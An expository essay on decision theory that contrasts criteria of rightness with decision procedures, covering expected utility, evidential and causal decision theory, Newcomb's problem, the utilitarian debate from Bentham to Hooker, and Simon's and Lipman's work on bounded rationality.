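# Decision theory as a criterion of rightness and as a decision procedure

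## A standard for choices and a method of choosing

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, between options whose outcomes they are unsure of. Economists, statisticians, psychologists and philosophers all work on it. The normative part, about how agents ought to choose, takes the agent's goals as given. In *Decision Theory*, Hansson (1994) writes that if a general wants to win a war, the decision theorist tries to tell the general how to do it and leaves aside whether the general should want to.

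A normative theory often comes down to one short rule, such as "choose the option with the highest expected utility". The rule may state what makes a choice correct, or it may be an instruction for the agent to follow when choosing. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) explains the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a note on a newer rival to the two theories described below. Checkmate decides who has won, but a player who went by that standard alone would play badly, because for most of the game no move delivers checkmate. Good players follow other rules, such as opening with the king's pawn, keeping the queen at home early on, and counting a rook as worth more than a bishop. These rules don't determine the winner, so a player who breaks all of them and still delivers checkmate wins.

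Checkmate here serves as a criterion of rightness, which is a standard that determines which choice is correct, whether or not anyone consults it. The advice about pawns and queens belongs to a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to make choices, such as a calculation, a rule of thumb or a program. The two terms come from utilitarian ethics. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston 2014) calls views that separate the two "indirect utilitarianism".

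The best procedure for meeting a standard may not mention that standard. Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism: criterion of rightness vs. decision procedure*, gives the case of a gun with a crooked sight. The criterion is to hit the target, and the better procedure is to aim two feet to the right of it. In another case, Askell supposes that meditating well means clearing the mind of thoughts, and that people who try to do this are less successful than people who attend to their breathing. The shooter can think about the goal while correcting for the sight, but the meditator does best to stop thinking about the goal. Askell also invents a moral theory on which an action is right only if it did not result from deliberation about what is right. Nobody could follow this theory by deliberating about what is right, but Askell points out that it is consistent.

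A disposition is a settled tendency to choose in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as a tendency to keep promises. An agent can have a disposition without being able to state any rule behind it, and other people can often detect the disposition before the agent acts.

### Expected utility

Most normative decision theories use three quantities. The probability of a state of the world measures, from 0 to 1, how likely the agent thinks that state is. The utility of an outcome measures how strongly the agent prefers it, or ought to prefer it, to the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

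Hansson's example is whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella keeps its owner dry but is a nuisance to carry, and the best outcome is a dry day without one:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 15 | 15 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 18 |

If the probability of rain is 0.1, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 15 = 15. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so leaving it is the better choice. If the probability is 0.5, taking the umbrella still has an expected utility of 15, but leaving it has only 9, so taking it is better. The two options are equal when the probability of rain is one in six. In general, the expected utility of an option whose possible outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, … uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

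The formula does not require anyone to compute it. A walker who glances at a fairly clear sky and leaves the umbrella behind has chosen correctly by this standard without doing any arithmetic.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Taking an umbrella does not affect the weather, but an act often does bear on how likely a state is. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student who reasons that studying is pointless because it would spoil her fun for nothing whether she is going to pass or fail. She mistakenly treats passing as a fixed fact on which her studying has no bearing. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. If she gives herself a 90 per cent chance of passing with study and 20 per cent without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and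 not studying −0.6.

So the weight on each state has to be its probability *if* the agent performs the act, and two readings of that "if" give two different decision theories.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its weights are ordinary conditional probabilities. Where A is an act, the sum runs over the possible states S, and U(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S obtains:

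EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S), where P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A).

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. In one common version, its weights are the probabilities that a state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act:

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(if the agent were to do A, S would obtain) × U(A, S).

The two sets of weights usually agree, because acts are usually evidence for what they cause. They differ when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. Weirich (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will come up heads, but does not cause it to.

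### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories conflict is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this and cannot now change what the box contains.

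| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends taking one box. Suppose, as Schwarz does, that the agent is 95 per cent confident in the prediction and that utility is proportional to money. One-boxing is then worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, while two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Any predictor accuracy above 50.05 per cent gives the same recommendation.

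CDT recommends taking both boxes. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is already there. The choice doesn't affect whether it is there, so p is the same for either act. One-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which comes to p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it does better in every state.

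One-boxers argue that the agent should take one box because nearly everyone who did so went home with a million, while nearly everyone who took two went home with a thousand, and the agent is free to join either group. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to have as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so two-boxers see no reason to wait for the advice before following it. Schwarz reports that they answer the one-boxers' record with a comparison to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

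Nozick supported dominance with a parallel case. Someone may have inherited a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. This person would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player, with or without the gene, but chooses baseball because that choice would be a sign of not having the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", though he warned that a clear case cannot by itself settle a hard one, since whatever makes the hard one hard might also change the answer. Defenders of EDT reply to medical cases like this that a person who feels drawn to scholarship already has evidence of the gene, and that acting on the feeling adds none.

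Opinion on Newcomb's problem has stayed divided. Among the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers who tried to solve it, Nozick counted 89 for one box and 37 for two, as he reported in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Professional philosophers lean the other way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 per cent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives figures of 73 and 21 per cent for the 48 decision theorists in that group.

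The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem but doesn't need an implausible predictor. Two prisoners, held separately, must each choose once whether to confess or stay silent, and they will have no later dealings with each other. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing shortens one's own sentence whatever the other prisoner does, so CDT recommends it. Two prisoners who follow CDT therefore serve five years each, when they would have served one each if both had stayed silent. Suppose instead that each is 80 per cent confident that the other will choose the same way, because they are much alike. By EDT's weights, a prisoner can expect four years after confessing and 2.4 after staying silent, so EDT recommends silence. *Prisoners' Dilemma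 Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) makes the match with Newcomb's problem exact by changing the payoffs. Each prisoner may take a visible thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other leaves their own thousand.

### Guiding, assessing and explaining

People use decision theory in three ways. An agent can use it to decide what to do. An onlooker can use it to assess whether someone chose rationally. A psychologist or an economist can use it to explain and predict behaviour, by finding beliefs and desires that would make sense of what people do. In *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued that no single version of the theory can do even two of these jobs. Buchak (2009), in a review of the book, found this part of his argument mostly convincing.

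An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows one source of the strain. They asked people to imagine a disease that threatened 600 lives. People tended to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of no deaths, they tended to prefer the gamble. A theory has to treat the two wordings as different options to explain these choices, but should presumably treat them as the same to assess them.

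Guidance and assessment differ for a different reason. An agent can deliberate only with what is available to her, while an assessor may also fault the way she set up the problem, for instance because an option never occurred to her. Bermúdez nonetheless held that a theory that cannot guide choices cannot assess them either, because its authority over choices comes only from its role in deliberation. Buchak replied that if assessment covers matters about which the agent cannot deliberate, its authority must come from somewhere else. Buchak thought it more plausible that a theory could be a sound standard of assessment without being much use as a guide. The alternative, in Buchak's view, is to assess agents only on what they do with the facts they have, which is a weaker standard. The dispute bears on the chess analogy because a criterion of rightness is used for assessment and a decision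 procedure is used for guidance.

### Correct choices and worse results

In Newcomb's problem, the gap between a standard for choices and a method of choosing can be measured in dollars. An agent who two-boxes because CDT counts it as correct expects to get about $1,000. She knows that most people who take one box, which is incorrect by her standard, leave with $1 million. Several of the two-boxers who wrote to *Scientific American* regretted this but kept to their answer.

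In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) wrote that one-boxers like to taunt two-boxers for being poor. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He then asked whether one-boxers had to accept at least that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, and concluded, with regret, that they did not. If a predictor announces a million for whoever makes the choice that is irrational by EDT, anyone who believes the announcement will see making that choice as strong evidence that they will get the million. That makes the choice rational by EDT, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis called the result a standoff.

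EDT also has an awkward case, which Schwarz sets as an exercise. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays a hundred thousand. An agent who follows EDT would take both boxes after seeing inside, whatever she saw, and a predictor who foresaw that would have left the opaque box empty. She therefore pays to keep its contents hidden. If she could trust herself to take only the opaque box even after seeing its contents, she could keep the money.

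A causal decision theorist who learns about the predictor early enough can cultivate a disposition to one-box, which the predictor will detect and reward. Weirich allows that CDT can endorse this preparation as rational while still holding that the act of one-boxing is irrational. MacAskill likewise says of comparable cases that the act is wrong but comes from the right disposition to have. The disposition earns her the million only if she really has it, and in that case she will leave the extra thousand behind. An agent who reliably chooses correctly by CDT when she faces the boxes can therefore expect to end up with less money than one who reliably chooses wrongly, even though CDT ranks her options by money.

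## How utilitarians separated the standard from the method, 1789 to 1994

Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right when no other option available to the agent would have produced more total well-being, and wrong otherwise. Critics have long objected that the view is self-defeating, because people who tried to live by it would do harm. *Act utilitarianism* lists several ways this could happen. People who worked out the effects of every choice would be very slow. When the effects were uncertain, they would tend to judge in their own favour. They could not rely on each other's plans, since everyone would keep reconsidering whether they could do better. They would also break promises and neglect friends whenever they calculated that doing so would produce more well-being.

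All of this can happen without bad intentions. Askell describes a naive utilitarian who promises to watch someone's purse and then gives it to the first needy stranger. The stranger gains, but people will trust this utilitarian less in future. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, the philosopher Brad Hooker finds evidence of self-serving bias in politics, where most people believe that the party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country.

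These critics measure utilitarianism by its own standard, since their complaint is that calculating lowers well-being. Utilitarians built their answer on that fact.

### Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick

Jeremy Bentham, the earliest of the three classic utilitarians, argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that people who attack the principle of utility draw their reasons from it without noticing. Their arguments, if they prove anything, "prove not that the principle is wrong" but that someone has misapplied it. When a senior official called the principle dangerous, Bentham pretended not to understand how it could be contrary to utility "to consult utility".

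In the same book, Bentham gives a method for measuring how much good an act tends to do. For each person affected, one adds up the pleasures and subtracts the pains, allowing for how intense, lasting, certain and near they are and what further pleasures or pains they bring. One then combines the results for everybody. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgment, but calculation remained his model of good moral thinking. He wrote that the process may "be always kept in view", and that people's actual thinking would be more exact the closer it came to the full version.

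John Stuart Mill went further in *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1861). He compared the objection that there is no time to calculate before acting to saying that nobody can live by Christianity because there is no time to read through the Bible before each act. He argued that people have learned over the whole of human history what kinds of act do good, and that they keep this knowledge in "secondary principles", such as the rules against murder and theft. Mill compared these to the *Nautical Almanac*, the astronomical tables that navigators use. Sailors have no time to work out the tables at sea, so they "go to sea with it ready calculated". Mill thought that philosophers could improve the rules, and that people need to appeal to utility directly only when the rules conflict.

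Mill also warned against confusing a standard with a motive. Saving a drowning person is right even if the rescuer hopes to be paid. Mill estimated that "ninety-nine hundredths of all our actions" are done from motives other than duty, and he saw nothing wrong with these actions as long as the rule of duty does not condemn them.

A sailor who uses an almanac still relies on calculation, though somebody else did it in advance. Henry Sidgwick allowed for a wider gap between standard and method, since he thought people might produce more happiness by not aiming at general happiness at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* quotes his remark that the end supplying "the criterion of rightness" need not always be "the end at which we consciously aim". In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick held that people should always obey the dictates of reason, but that this does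 not mean they should promote consciously moral motives without limit. He also wrote that anyone who accepts an ultimate end implicitly accepts, as a "method of ethics", whatever reasoning reveals which acts best promote it. Which reasoning does this depends partly on facts about the people who have to use it.

### Bales and the purpose of an ethical theory

These books made the distinction only in passing. R. Eugene Bales devoted a 1971 article to it, *Act-Utilitarianism: Account of Right-Making Characteristics or Decision-Making Procedure?* He tried to show only that one popular family of objections does not count against act utilitarianism, not that the theory is true. Bales (1973) gave a Polish version of the argument in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What should we expect of act utilitarianism?").

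Some of these objections concern time and information. Some critics argued that a person who stops to weigh whether to rescue a drowning man has in effect chosen to let him drown. Others pointed out that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian would have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Utilitarians usually answered that people can rely on rules of thumb, and the critics asked how anyone could know, without calculating, that a rule suits the case.

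Another objection concerns what would happen if everyone reasoned as a utilitarian. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman living in wartime England, where the government has asked people to keep their rooms no warmer than 50°F to save gas and electricity. The Frenchman expects nearly everyone to comply, so that a few warm rooms would make a few people more comfortable without affecting the war. He therefore heats his own to 70°F. If he is wrong and most people ignore the request, the war is lost whatever he does, so he is still better off warm. Brandt objected that if everyone in England reasoned like this, England would lose. J. J. C. Smart, a leading act utilitarian, replied that the Frenchman could take it as a fact that few people reason as he does. Smart used game theory to address the case of a society made up entirely of act utilitarians.

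Bales thought both sides had failed to ask what an ethical theory is supposed to provide. It may provide an account of right-making characteristics, which identifies the property that all and only right acts have and that makes them right. He illustrated the condition that the property must make acts right with Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro proposes that pious things are what all the gods love. Socrates does not dispute that the gods love all pious things and no others, but he and Euthyphro agree that the gods love these things *because* they are pious. Being loved by the gods therefore cannot be what makes them pious.

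A theory may instead provide a decision-making procedure, a method for picking out the right act under a description that helps in practice. Suppose the Frenchman asks whether to heat his room and hears that he should do so if and only if it would maximise utility. If act utilitarianism is true, this answer is correct, but it doesn't tell him whether to turn on the gas.

Bales argued that a theory can explain what makes acts right without supplying a procedure for choosing them. His extreme example is the statement that right acts are the ones that have the property of rightness, which is certainly true but doesn't help anyone choose. Right acts could therefore be the ones that maximise utility even if estimating and comparing consequences is a hopeless way to find them. Utilitarians and their critics had both assumed that anyone who accepts the utilitarian account of rightness must also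 accept that way of deciding.

Without this assumption, the objections about the drowning man and the endless calculation count only against a method. Brandt's objection is harder to classify, and Bales considered two readings. If it concerns which acts are right, it assumes that extra heating would not harm the war effort. That cannot be true when everyone turns up the heating, so the standard does not approve of everyone's doing so. If the objection concerns reasoning, it shows that a whole population could go wrong by estimating consequences one person at a time, which is again a fault in the method. Bales conceded, however, that if the standard itself makes it right for the Frenchman to stay warm while his neighbours go cold, Brandt has found a serious gap in it. Separating the standard from the method does not answer the charge that utilitarianism approves of the wrong acts.

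Bales added that a decision procedure for act utilitarianism can fail only by not picking out the acts that are right on the utilitarian account. Anyone who complains that calculation backfires is therefore judging it by that account. This is close to Bentham's point about misapplied principles, but Bentham had never said that calculating might itself be the misapplication.

Smart had written that act utilitarianism was meant to give people a method of deciding what to do. Bales saw no reason why later utilitarians should be bound by the mistakes of earlier ones.

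### Hare's two levels and Railton's husband

Bales admitted that he didn't know how a utilitarian could identify the best act in every case. He advised looking at which ways of deciding had worked in similar situations and asking theorists for better ones. R. M. Hare gave a more definite answer in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which divides moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they choose which principles to teach, and settle conflicts between them, by asking what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone involved. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could do all moral thinking at the critical level. Human beings lack this knowledge and impartiality, so they do better to rely on the intuitive level in most situations,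 especially when hurried or tempted.

The principles at the intuitive level are more than tools for finding the act with the best consequences. Someone with the best decision procedure values honesty and friendship for their own sake, and would feel guilty at the thought of setting them aside. *Act utilitarianism* contrasts these principles with the guidelines of a shopper who judges tomatoes by colour and firmness because she wants the tastiest one. She would drop a guideline as soon as she learned that it pointed to the wrong tomato.

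Peter Railton asked how such a person could still count as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their consequences, whether or not well-being is the only consequence that matters. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), he described a husband, John, who takes excellent care of his wife. When a friend praises him, John explains that he can do a great deal of good by looking after her because he knows her needs better than anyone else. His wife might well be hurt to hear this. Railton compared John with another husband, Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her, and whose love is not based on any calculation. But Juan also thinks that a marriage like his has to be defensible in a world with so much need, and he would live differently if he came to believe that it did no good.

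Juan is what Railton called a sophisticated consequentialist. He has a standing commitment to living in a way that meets the consequentialist standard, but no commitment to any particular way of making decisions. He need not think about the standard when he acts, but he would change his motives if they failed it. Juan might spend money on visiting his unhappy wife when the same money would do more good as a gift to famine relief. The visit is then wrong by the consequentialist standard, although if he were cold enough to stay away, he might do less good over his whole life. Railton accepted this awkward result and concluded that Juan should have a character that sometimes leads him to act knowingly against his duty.

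Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that the best procedure would resemble ordinary morality in the case of parents, because every child needs someone who takes special responsibility for it and parents are usually the people most disposed to do so. A reader who commented on Askell's post was more suspicious, writing that utilitarians have an incentive to make their theory look acceptable and often assert without argument that it supports a strong preference for one's own children. Askell thought that the standard could sometimes guide large decisions directly, such as where to give money or what career to choose. People can make these decisions slowly, the stakes justify the effort, and calculation is less likely to lead them to break a promise or hurt a friend.

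### The objection that the standard is idle

If nobody should use the utilitarian standard to make decisions, it may seem useless. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that act utilitarianism would be "wholly impracticable" even if someone solved the problems of calculating utility. By 1994, Bales's distinction had become the standard reply to such complaints. A theory that only states what makes acts right can fail to help anyone choose without being false. This answers the charge that the theory is false, but it will disappoint people who hoped for guidance.

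Bales argued that a true account of rightness would also be useful, because it would tell people what to look for and let them test their rules of thumb. He imagined someone in a burning building who starts to calculate the mass of his body to find out whether a jump would kill him. This person would die in the fire, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are no help in dealing with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a financial example. Total return is what makes a stock investment good, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund. An investor who never thinks about returns when buying still needs them to compare investment policies.

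Bales suggested that a rule succeeds if accepting it would increase the number of right acts. Hooker shows why a consequentialist might reject that measure. Suppose one procedure leads to 990 acts with the best possible consequences and 10 disasters, while another leads to 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of the best. The second produces no right acts, but it may well produce more good, so many consequentialists would judge the procedures directly by their consequences.

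The effects of adopting a procedure are also as hard to trace as those of an act. *Act utilitarianism* mentions Hitler's ancestors, who could not have known that having children would contribute to the Holocaust. Smart assumed that the remote effects of most acts fade until they can be ignored, but admitted that he could not prove it. Utilitarians reply that some judgments are safe anyway, since a parent who tortures and kills his children is overwhelmingly likely to do harm. This reply supports prohibitions on cruelty, but it helps much less in choosing between two reasonable codes of conduct that differ in detail. The standard can guide that choice only if the foreseeable effects are a fair indication of the rest.

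### The objection that it permits a secret morality

Act-consequentialists recommend to each person the procedure that would produce the best results if *that* person adopted it. Hooker notes that the recommended procedure may therefore vary from person to person. Sidgwick saw that if a small group could calculate reliably and most people could not, it might be best for the group to calculate and for everyone else to follow simple rules. It might also be best not to tell the others about this arrangement if knowing about it would make them behave worse. Sidgwick accepted that an act could be right only because it stayed secret, and added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret as well.

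Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under it, a few people know the real justification of morality and manage a population that does not. Williams raised a related objection to Hare, who had assigned both roles to each person. On Hare's account, a person believes at the intuitive level that honesty matters in itself, but at the critical level regards that belief as a useful device. Williams doubted that anyone could sincerely hold the belief while regarding it as a device.

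Many philosophers rule out secret moralities by requiring that moral principles be fit for public knowledge. John Rawls's version, which Hooker endorses, requires that "general awareness of their universal acceptance would have desirable effects". Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer rejected the requirement in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argued that publicity has consequences, so a consequentialist must accept that it can sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly or recommend in public. They thought consequentialists could accept this and still feel disapproval of some of these acts.

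Utilitarians can also avoid the division by holding that nobody should calculate, including the supposed experts. The biases that make ordinary people calculate badly give this view some support, since they would also lead people to overrate their own expertise. But the argument depends on facts about human beings, and it would fail for any group that did calculate well. A utilitarian can therefore oppose a secret elite in practice but cannot say that secrecy is wrong in principle.

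### Hooker's objection

Hooker accepts nearly everything act-consequentialists say about how to make decisions, including that people should mostly follow rules. He disagrees with them about cases where following those rules leads to an act that their theory condemns.

In his example, an employee left work early yesterday, and her boss asks whether she did. The boss and the other staff were elsewhere at the time, so a lie would almost certainly succeed. The truth will annoy the boss and cause tension between them. Suppose lying therefore has the higher expected value. The procedure that act-consequentialists recommend includes a rule against lying that allows exceptions only to prevent disasters, and no disaster threatens here. If the employee follows this procedure and tells the truth, she acts wrongly by the theory's own standard, because lying had the higher expected value.

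Act-consequentialists answer that which procedure does the most good is a separate question from which act does. Whether to blame the employee is a further question, and they usually answer that people should blame her if and only if blaming her would do the most good. Hooker replies that this last answer makes matters worse. Under it, people could be required to blame someone who used the recommended procedure and performed the right act, simply because the blame had good effects. He grants that the combination of views is consistent but calls it "extremely counterintuitive", because he thinks an act deserves blame only if it is wrong.

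An act-consequentialist could accept the link between blame and wrongdoing and treat faithful use of the recommended procedure as an excuse. Hooker leaves room for this. The excuse is natural for people who follow a good rule without knowing that it has led to a worse result, but the employee in the example may know that a lie would have better results. Railton's Juan is in the same position, and so is a causal decision theorist who has made herself into a one-boxer and now knowingly forgoes $1,000. Each has a disposition that meets the relevant theory's standard but knowingly acts in a way that fails it. This is consistent, because a disposition and an act are different things. But if a theory implies that people should become unresponsive to its verdicts, its defenders need to explain why those verdicts should matter to people when they act.

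Hooker remedies this by putting the rules into the standard. His rule-consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if people in general internalised it. The honest employee then does nothing wrong. But the theory sometimes forbids the act with the best consequences, and critics call this incoherent because the theory selects its rules by their consequences. Hooker answers that the case for rule-consequentialism can rest on how well it fits people's considered convictions about which acts are wrong, and need not begin from a commitment to producing the best consequences. That will not persuade utilitarians who distrust those convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many utilitarians do distrust them, even in the case of a doctor who could secretly kill one patient to save five.

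## The cost of deciding and the regress it starts, 1955 to 1991

Utilitarians distinguished the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure because calculating can do harm. Economists and statisticians came to make a similar distinction because calculating takes time and effort, which their theories left out.

The "economic man" of mid-century textbooks knew his options, ranked every outcome consistently and could work out which option was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon tried to replace him with someone who has only the information and computing power of real people. Simon saw no evidence that people perform the textbook calculations when a choice is at all complex. He estimated that eight moves by each player from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ sequences of play. By looking for a move that led to a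 clearly won position and stopping when he found one, he could choose after examining fewer than 100 sequences.

### Satisficing

Simon calls this method satisficing. A satisficer decides what counts as good enough, examines options in turn and takes the first that qualifies. Simon gives the example of a homeowner who will sell for $15,000 or more. Treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory can be reasonable, because the owner may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next.

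To see how such a rule performs, suppose that the seller gets one offer each week, that every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and that each week of waiting costs $200.

| Lowest price the seller accepts | Chance that an offer qualifies | Average weeks to a sale | Average sale price | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100% | 1 | $15,000 | $14,800 |
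| $15,000 | 50% | 2 | $17,500 | $17,100 |
| $18,000 | 20% | 5 | $19,000 | $18,000 |
| $19,000 | 10% | 10 | $19,500 | $17,500 |

The best limit is $18,000. The next offer then has a one-in-five chance of beating the limit, and offers that beat it do so by $1,000 on average. Waiting another week therefore brings an expected gain of $200, which equals the cost of waiting.

A seller who guesses a limit of $15,000 ends up $900 worse off on average than one who uses the best limit. Using the guess only requires comparing each offer with $15,000, while finding the best limit requires knowing the range of offers and solving an equation. If an adviser charged $1,500 to find it, the seller would do better to keep the guess. But the seller can't be sure the advice is worth only $900 until somebody has done the adviser's calculation.

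### Substantive and procedural rationality

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes the rationality of a choice from the rationality of the process that led to it. He calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

The problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs has one correct answer, and an economist who knows the prices and contents of the available foods can find it without knowing how the person thinks. For many other problems, nobody can find the correct answer in a reasonable time. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion routes to compare. Simon argued that a useful theory of rationality for such problems would describe efficient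 ways of finding good solutions, since there is no point in prescribing the best one to somebody who cannot find it.

Simon had faced the same difficulty in industry, when he and three colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's level of production. An exact solution would have taken too much computing, so they assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve, which made the best plan easy to calculate. They expected the best plan in the model to be a good plan for the factory, but not necessarily the best, because they didn't believe real costs followed that curve. They used maximising as a decision procedure, whereas the utilitarians had used it as the standard of rightness.

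Simon's terms "substantive" and "procedural" both refer to standards, the first for choices and the second for methods of choosing, so they do not quite match the utilitarians' distinction between a standard and a method.

### Counting the cost of thought

Simon granted that one could describe satisficing as a kind of optimising, by putting a price on computation and working out the best moment to stop. The statistician I. J. Good favoured this approach. Good's "type I" rationality maximises expected utility and ignores the cost of thinking, while "type II" rationality counts that cost as part of what is to be optimised. If an agent thinks for a time *t*, the type II value of doing so is

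(expected utility of the act she will then choose) − (cost of thinking for time *t*).

In simple cases, an agent should keep thinking as long as she expects another minute of thought to improve her choice by more than she loses by taking that minute. Computer scientists later applied a similar idea, called bounded optimality, to whole programs.

The decision analyst Rex Brown (2012) recalls in *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* that in 1989 he had to decide whether to have his arthritic hip replaced at once or wait about ten years. If he had the surgery at once, he put the chance of needing a second operation at 40 per cent, with a utility of 50 if he needed one and 90 if he did not. Immediate surgery was therefore worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74, against 60 for waiting. He could have studied the question further, but he didn't expect this to improve his choice enough to be worth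 the trouble.

Brown holds that ideal choices conform to decision theory, but that formal models have rarely brought people closer to the ideal than unaided judgment has. In his experience, intuition, recognizing familiar patterns and watching for one's own biases usually work better, especially in combination. He presents this as an impression from some 50 years of practice, not as a scientific finding. Daniel Kahneman told him of a similar disappointment. Around 1973, Kahneman expected decision analysis to "conquer the world", but his attempt to introduce it at Israel's foreign ministry failed.

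### The regress

Type II rationality has a problem of its own. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that expected utility theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. The theory requires this because it assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

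Suppose an agent wants to spend the right amount of thought on a choice. Working out that amount also takes time and effort, so she has to decide how much thought to give to *that* question, then how much to give to this second decision, and so on without end. If she must settle each new question before the one that led to it, she will never act.

The stakes may shrink at each step. Brown mentions a rule of thumb that a decision with $100,000 at stake merits about $1,000 of effort, and says it would be senseless to spend another $1,000 deciding how to spend the first. If the same 1 per cent rule applied at every level, the agent would spend $10 on the second question and ten cents on the third, and the total would stay below $1,011. An infinite series of decisions can therefore have a finite cost, but a person cannot make infinitely many decisions. The questions may not get easier either,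 since Brown finds decisions about gathering information more complex to think through than the choices the information is for.

People do stop. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin sees the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop at some finite point.

### Lipman's fixed point

Many economists explained imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure once its costs are counted. The regress threatened this way of building models. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks why someone who finds it too costly to choose the best act should be able to choose the best procedure.

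In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so a realistic model has to treat both payoffs as possible for her, though one of them is logically impossible. She can also try to find out, for instance with a calculator. But she may not know whether her calculator can handle the problem, so the model must also include this uncertainty and ways of reducing it, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which brings further options.

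Lipman asked whether this process ever finishes. Let *F*(*O*) be the enlarged set of options that results from adding to *O* every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about *O*. The process finishes if it reaches a set for which

*O* = *F*(*O*).

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. The finite levels are generally not enough to reach one, because an agent could use one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on, and this procedure does not belong to any finite level. Lipman therefore used infinite ordinal numbers to continue the sequence beyond the finite levels, and proved that it always reaches a fixed point. The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on, but the limit can be very large.

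At the fixed point, the model contains every option the agent has, including every way of thinking further. Lipman argues that we can then safely assume she takes the option that seems best to her, since nothing else could explain her choice. The levels are steps in the economist's construction of the model, so she does not have to work through them herself.

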